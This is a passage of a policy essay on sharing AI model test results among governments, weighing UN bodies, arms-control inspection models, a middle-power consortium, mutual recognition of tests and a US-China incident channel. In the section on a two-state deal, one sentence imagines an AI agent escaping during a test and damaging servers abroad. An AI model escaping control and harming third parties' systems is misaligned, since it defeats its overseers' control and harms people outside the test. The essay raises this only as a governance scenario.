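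Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also object, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the report does not settle how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The UN answers that members disclose their interests and that no UN office reviews their findings. That guards against interference from inside the UN but does not address how the panel is funded. The panel gets no new UN budget, and the resolution invites donations from states, foundations and the private sector, which donors must make public.

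The Global Dialogue has the widest attendance. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where views were converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include a duty to share test results, which is unsurprising for a first meeting of two days. But ministries still have no more information about any particular model than they had before the meeting.

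In June, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up work on a "global AI cooperation organization" and invited all countries to join (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). On the same day, the G7 countries ended a summit in France where they had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. China's open invitation is attractive to countries that expect to be left out of those partners. Whether they would learn anything new by joining depends on the rules for Chinese developers, who release most of their models without published safety results.

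### Inspectors for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote their proposal after a two-day research sprint in April 2026, run by a centre at Uppsala University. About 60 arms control specialists, researchers and students took part. They used a database of 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the two states in a bilateral treaty inspect each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral arrangements use an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. These percentages fit 18 of 38 multilateral arrangements and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, and 38 and 61 add up to the 99 in the database. The researchers call this strong precedent for institutional inspectors in an AI treaty. The contrast with bilateral practice is sharp, but more than half of the multilateral arrangements did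 not use such inspectors, and several of the 18 that did may come from the same treaty.

Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The proposal therefore combines continuous monitoring, as at the CTBTO, with inspectors like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has worked with private industry. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a state asked or the data looked unusual.

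Under the proposal, some inspections would start automatically when computing patterns looked suspicious, without waiting for a state to make an accusation, because states rarely demand an inspection of a country backed by a great power.

An automatic trigger would, however, need a very low rate of false alarms. If the network checked each of 1,000 data centres every week, and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, inspectors would make 52 pointless visits a year. The negotiators of 1958 had the same problem with earthquakes that looked like explosions.

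The monitoring would also measure computing power, not the model abilities that a bank supervisor needs to know about. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better algorithms and training data would keep improving models even under a fixed limit on computing. Australia would not have learned about the breach of its Medicare portal from electricity records. The proposal is better suited to policing a limit on large training runs than to informing other governments about the models they produce.

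Earlier work looked for lessons in individual treaties. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. They concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this conclusion, because the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. But inspectors can miss things too. An Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

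Commercial secrecy has already helped block a similar scheme. The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the biological weapons treaty partly to protect proprietary information, and AI developers have at least as much to protect.

The IAEA is a poor model for equal access. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which decides whether to take a case to the UN Security Council. This helps put pressure on a suspected violator. The CTBTO is a better model for states that want to form their own view, because it sends its data to all member states.

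### A consortium of middle powers

Governments without a frontier developer could start without waiting for those that have one. Chatham House hoped the July Dialogue would become a foundation for cooperation among regions and middle powers (countries with some economic or technical weight that are not superpowers). It did not propose a particular organization, but the resources for one exist. Britain and Singapore have experienced testers, India has the computing power, the EU has legal powers over developers, and Kenya or Brazil could supply people to write and grade tests in their own languages.

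Such a group could test every important open-weight model as soon as it came out, test closed models through ordinary paid accounts, and give all its members the full records. For everyday uses such as hospital triage, this might provide most of what members need. The group could not obtain a closed model before release, and Britain's experience in September suggests that even having a very skilled member would not change that.

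The group would have some bargaining power. FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the launch of a study comparing how eight powers, including Brazil, India and South Africa, try to reduce AI risks. The study found common ground on testing before release and on incident reports, and it stressed the influence of "demand side" countries, which buy AI rather than build it. Members could agree that their public bodies would buy only models that came with a shared test report, since a developer would find it harder to ignore thirty health ministries than one. But a purchasing rule, like the EU's AI Act, gives governments little power over a model that its developer doesn't want to sell.

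Some of these countries also control supplies that the developers cannot do without. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips, among suppliers with 80% or more of their world markets. Threatening to withhold these supplies would be reckless, because the governments depend on American technology, and in some cases on American protection, and retaliation would hurt them badly. The shared purchasing rule is a weaker form of pressure but much easier to keep up.

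### Tests that several governments accept

Companies have their own reasons to want common tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators. A government could then accept another government's assessment if the methods and requirements were equivalent. Microsoft also wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. The five steps Microsoft proposes are mainly advice to American lawmakers, according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026).

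Costa Rica's delegate made a similar request at the Dialogue, asking for "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Costa Rica also wanted consistent documentation, comparable incident reports and tests in several languages. So a company that sells AI around the world and a small country that buys it both want results that are accepted across borders.

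Microsoft and Costa Rica may want different results. Microsoft could save a lot of money if fifty countries accepted one certificate. Costa Rica would gain much less from a certificate alone, because its officials could not check it or tell whether it covered Spanish. Accepting the certificate would help them if it came with the scores, methods and known limits.

A mistake in a shared test also affects every government that relies on the result. In the 2024 pilot, the fault in Singapore's first mathematics score was discovered because other governments had run the same test. Governments could guard against such mistakes by repeating perhaps one in five recognized tests, chosen at random, and would still save most of the work.

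### Why would frontier states and companies agree?

For a company, the best argument for shared testing is probably that it saves time. If all ten members of the Network tested a model one after another, each taking the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate, they would need 200 working days, or about nine months. American models lead Chinese ones by only about seven months, according to an estimate that Finke cites, so no American company would accept such a queue. Testing at the same time would avoid the queue, but the company's engineers would have to support all ten teams at once. Two teams working on behalf of everyone would be much easier for the company to accommodate.

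Outside tests could also make a company's promises more credible. In September Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. A developer that thinks its rivals are taking shortcuts will be tempted to do the same, and a common test could show whether the rivals are taking them. But credibility goes to companies with good results. Those with the worst results have the most reason to stay away, so a voluntary body would tend to receive good results. Microsoft's proposal for mandatory testing would fix this, at least in countries that adopted it.

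Governments of frontier states have less to gain directly, but they share the risk. A criminal who takes over servers in a country that received no warning can use them to attack targets in the United States. The receiving countries could also offer something in return, such as reports of attacks on their own systems or graders for languages that American testers don't speak. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by helping them with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. An AI body might offer tools for cyber defence to attract members.

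The risk of leaks grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose that each office receiving a document has a 1% chance of leaking it, and that the offices leak independently of one another. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%,

and with 190 recipients it is

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85%.

The chances that such a body could work for AI are unknown. A developer would be right to refuse to send transcripts to every government, but short warnings could still go to all of them.

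Washington would also lose some influence by sharing results. As long as few countries know what a new model can do, access to it is a favour the United States can grant its friends. Chatham House says the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive decision-making, which fits the G7's references to "trusted partners". The loss would be limited, because a country that had read the test results would still want the model itself.

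The strongest resistance is about control. The Inquirer reported that an American representative, Lovelace, said of the UN panel, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," and added that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. An office that only passed on results would take no authority from anyone, but American officials could fairly reply that foreign governments would use the results to ban or delay American products.

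So companies probably have more reason to agree than the US government does. China's plans might change that, because if a Chinese-led organization began giving its members test results along with free models, the US government would have a reason to offer something comparable.

### A deal between two states

The two frontier states may prefer to deal directly with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and two governments can set one up far faster than 190 can.

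A channel between Washington and Beijing would do nothing by itself for a third country. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and damaged servers in Brazil and China, Washington could alert Beijing through the channel, but Brazil might have to find out from its own technicians or the news. Even Australia, a close US ally, waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach.

Other governments might not learn exactly what the United States and China had agreed. After Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

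Arms control offers little help to governments that cannot test AI models themselves. The American and Soviet commission that settled disputes under the first START treaty, which cut the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, met in confidence and reported agreed outcomes to their own agencies. That suited a treaty covering only those two countries' weapons, but AI models are sold worldwide, so other governments need the results too.

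It would help a good deal if the two governments also promised to notify any state whose systems an incident had affected, at the same time as they notified each other. Microsoft proposes that each country name a point of contact and that governments set up secure channels for severe incidents, which could be used to send these notices. Neither government would have to reveal more about the model than the affected state needed to repair its systems.

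### Money, seats and disputes

Staffing would be a new body's largest problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty such engineers would cost $25 million to $150 million a year, compared with the CTBTO's entire 2025 budget of about $139 million. A more realistic plan would leave the testing to existing institutes and have a small central office send out results, train recipients and organize repeat tests.

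Assessed contributions, as at the CTBTO, give every member a claim on the service, but one large country that pays late can leave the whole organization short of money. Voluntary funding, as at the UN panel, is weaker still. Developers could pay for tests of their own models, provided the law fixed the fee in advance and the company could not choose its tester. Otherwise testers would compete to please the companies they test.

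Arms control bodies have divided up seats in several ways:

| Council | Seats | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | 35 | 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology; the members elect the other 22 for two years |
| OPCW council | 41 | The members elect all of them |
| CTBT council, once the treaty is in force | 51 | Each of six regions has a fixed number |

The CTBT's formula is the most useful of these for AI. Within each region, at least a third of the seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and for contributions such as monitoring stations, expertise or money. Under the same rule, the United States and China would almost certainly sit on an AI council, which would have little influence without them. But a country could also earn a seat by running tests or training its neighbours' staff, so Kenya and Singapore would have a reason to do more.

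The body would also need a place for experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested giving the UN panel a council of 40 states and a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The General Assembly chose 40 individual experts and no council of states. That arrangement suits a body that writes reports, but one that handled secret results would need governments to take responsibility for protecting them.

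Voting rules matter most in a dispute. Under the CTBT, at least 30 of the 51 council members must approve an on-site inspection, so a suspected country would have to keep 22 members from voting yes to block one. The START commission needed both sides to agree, which gave each a veto. The IAEA can refer a case to the Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes there, so either could block action against itself.

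Most disputes over AI results would be more technical than that. If a developer or a government challenged a score, a second institute could repeat the test and compare its code and transcripts with those of the first. If the results still differed, the body could publish both. A refusal to share results with a particular state is a political decision, which the council could settle by simple majority and explain in writing.

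A state might also leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement to limit AI, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A body that shares test results could adopt the same period and require a departing state to hand over the results for every model already under test. Otherwise, a government could leave as soon as one of its companies produced a result it wanted to hide.
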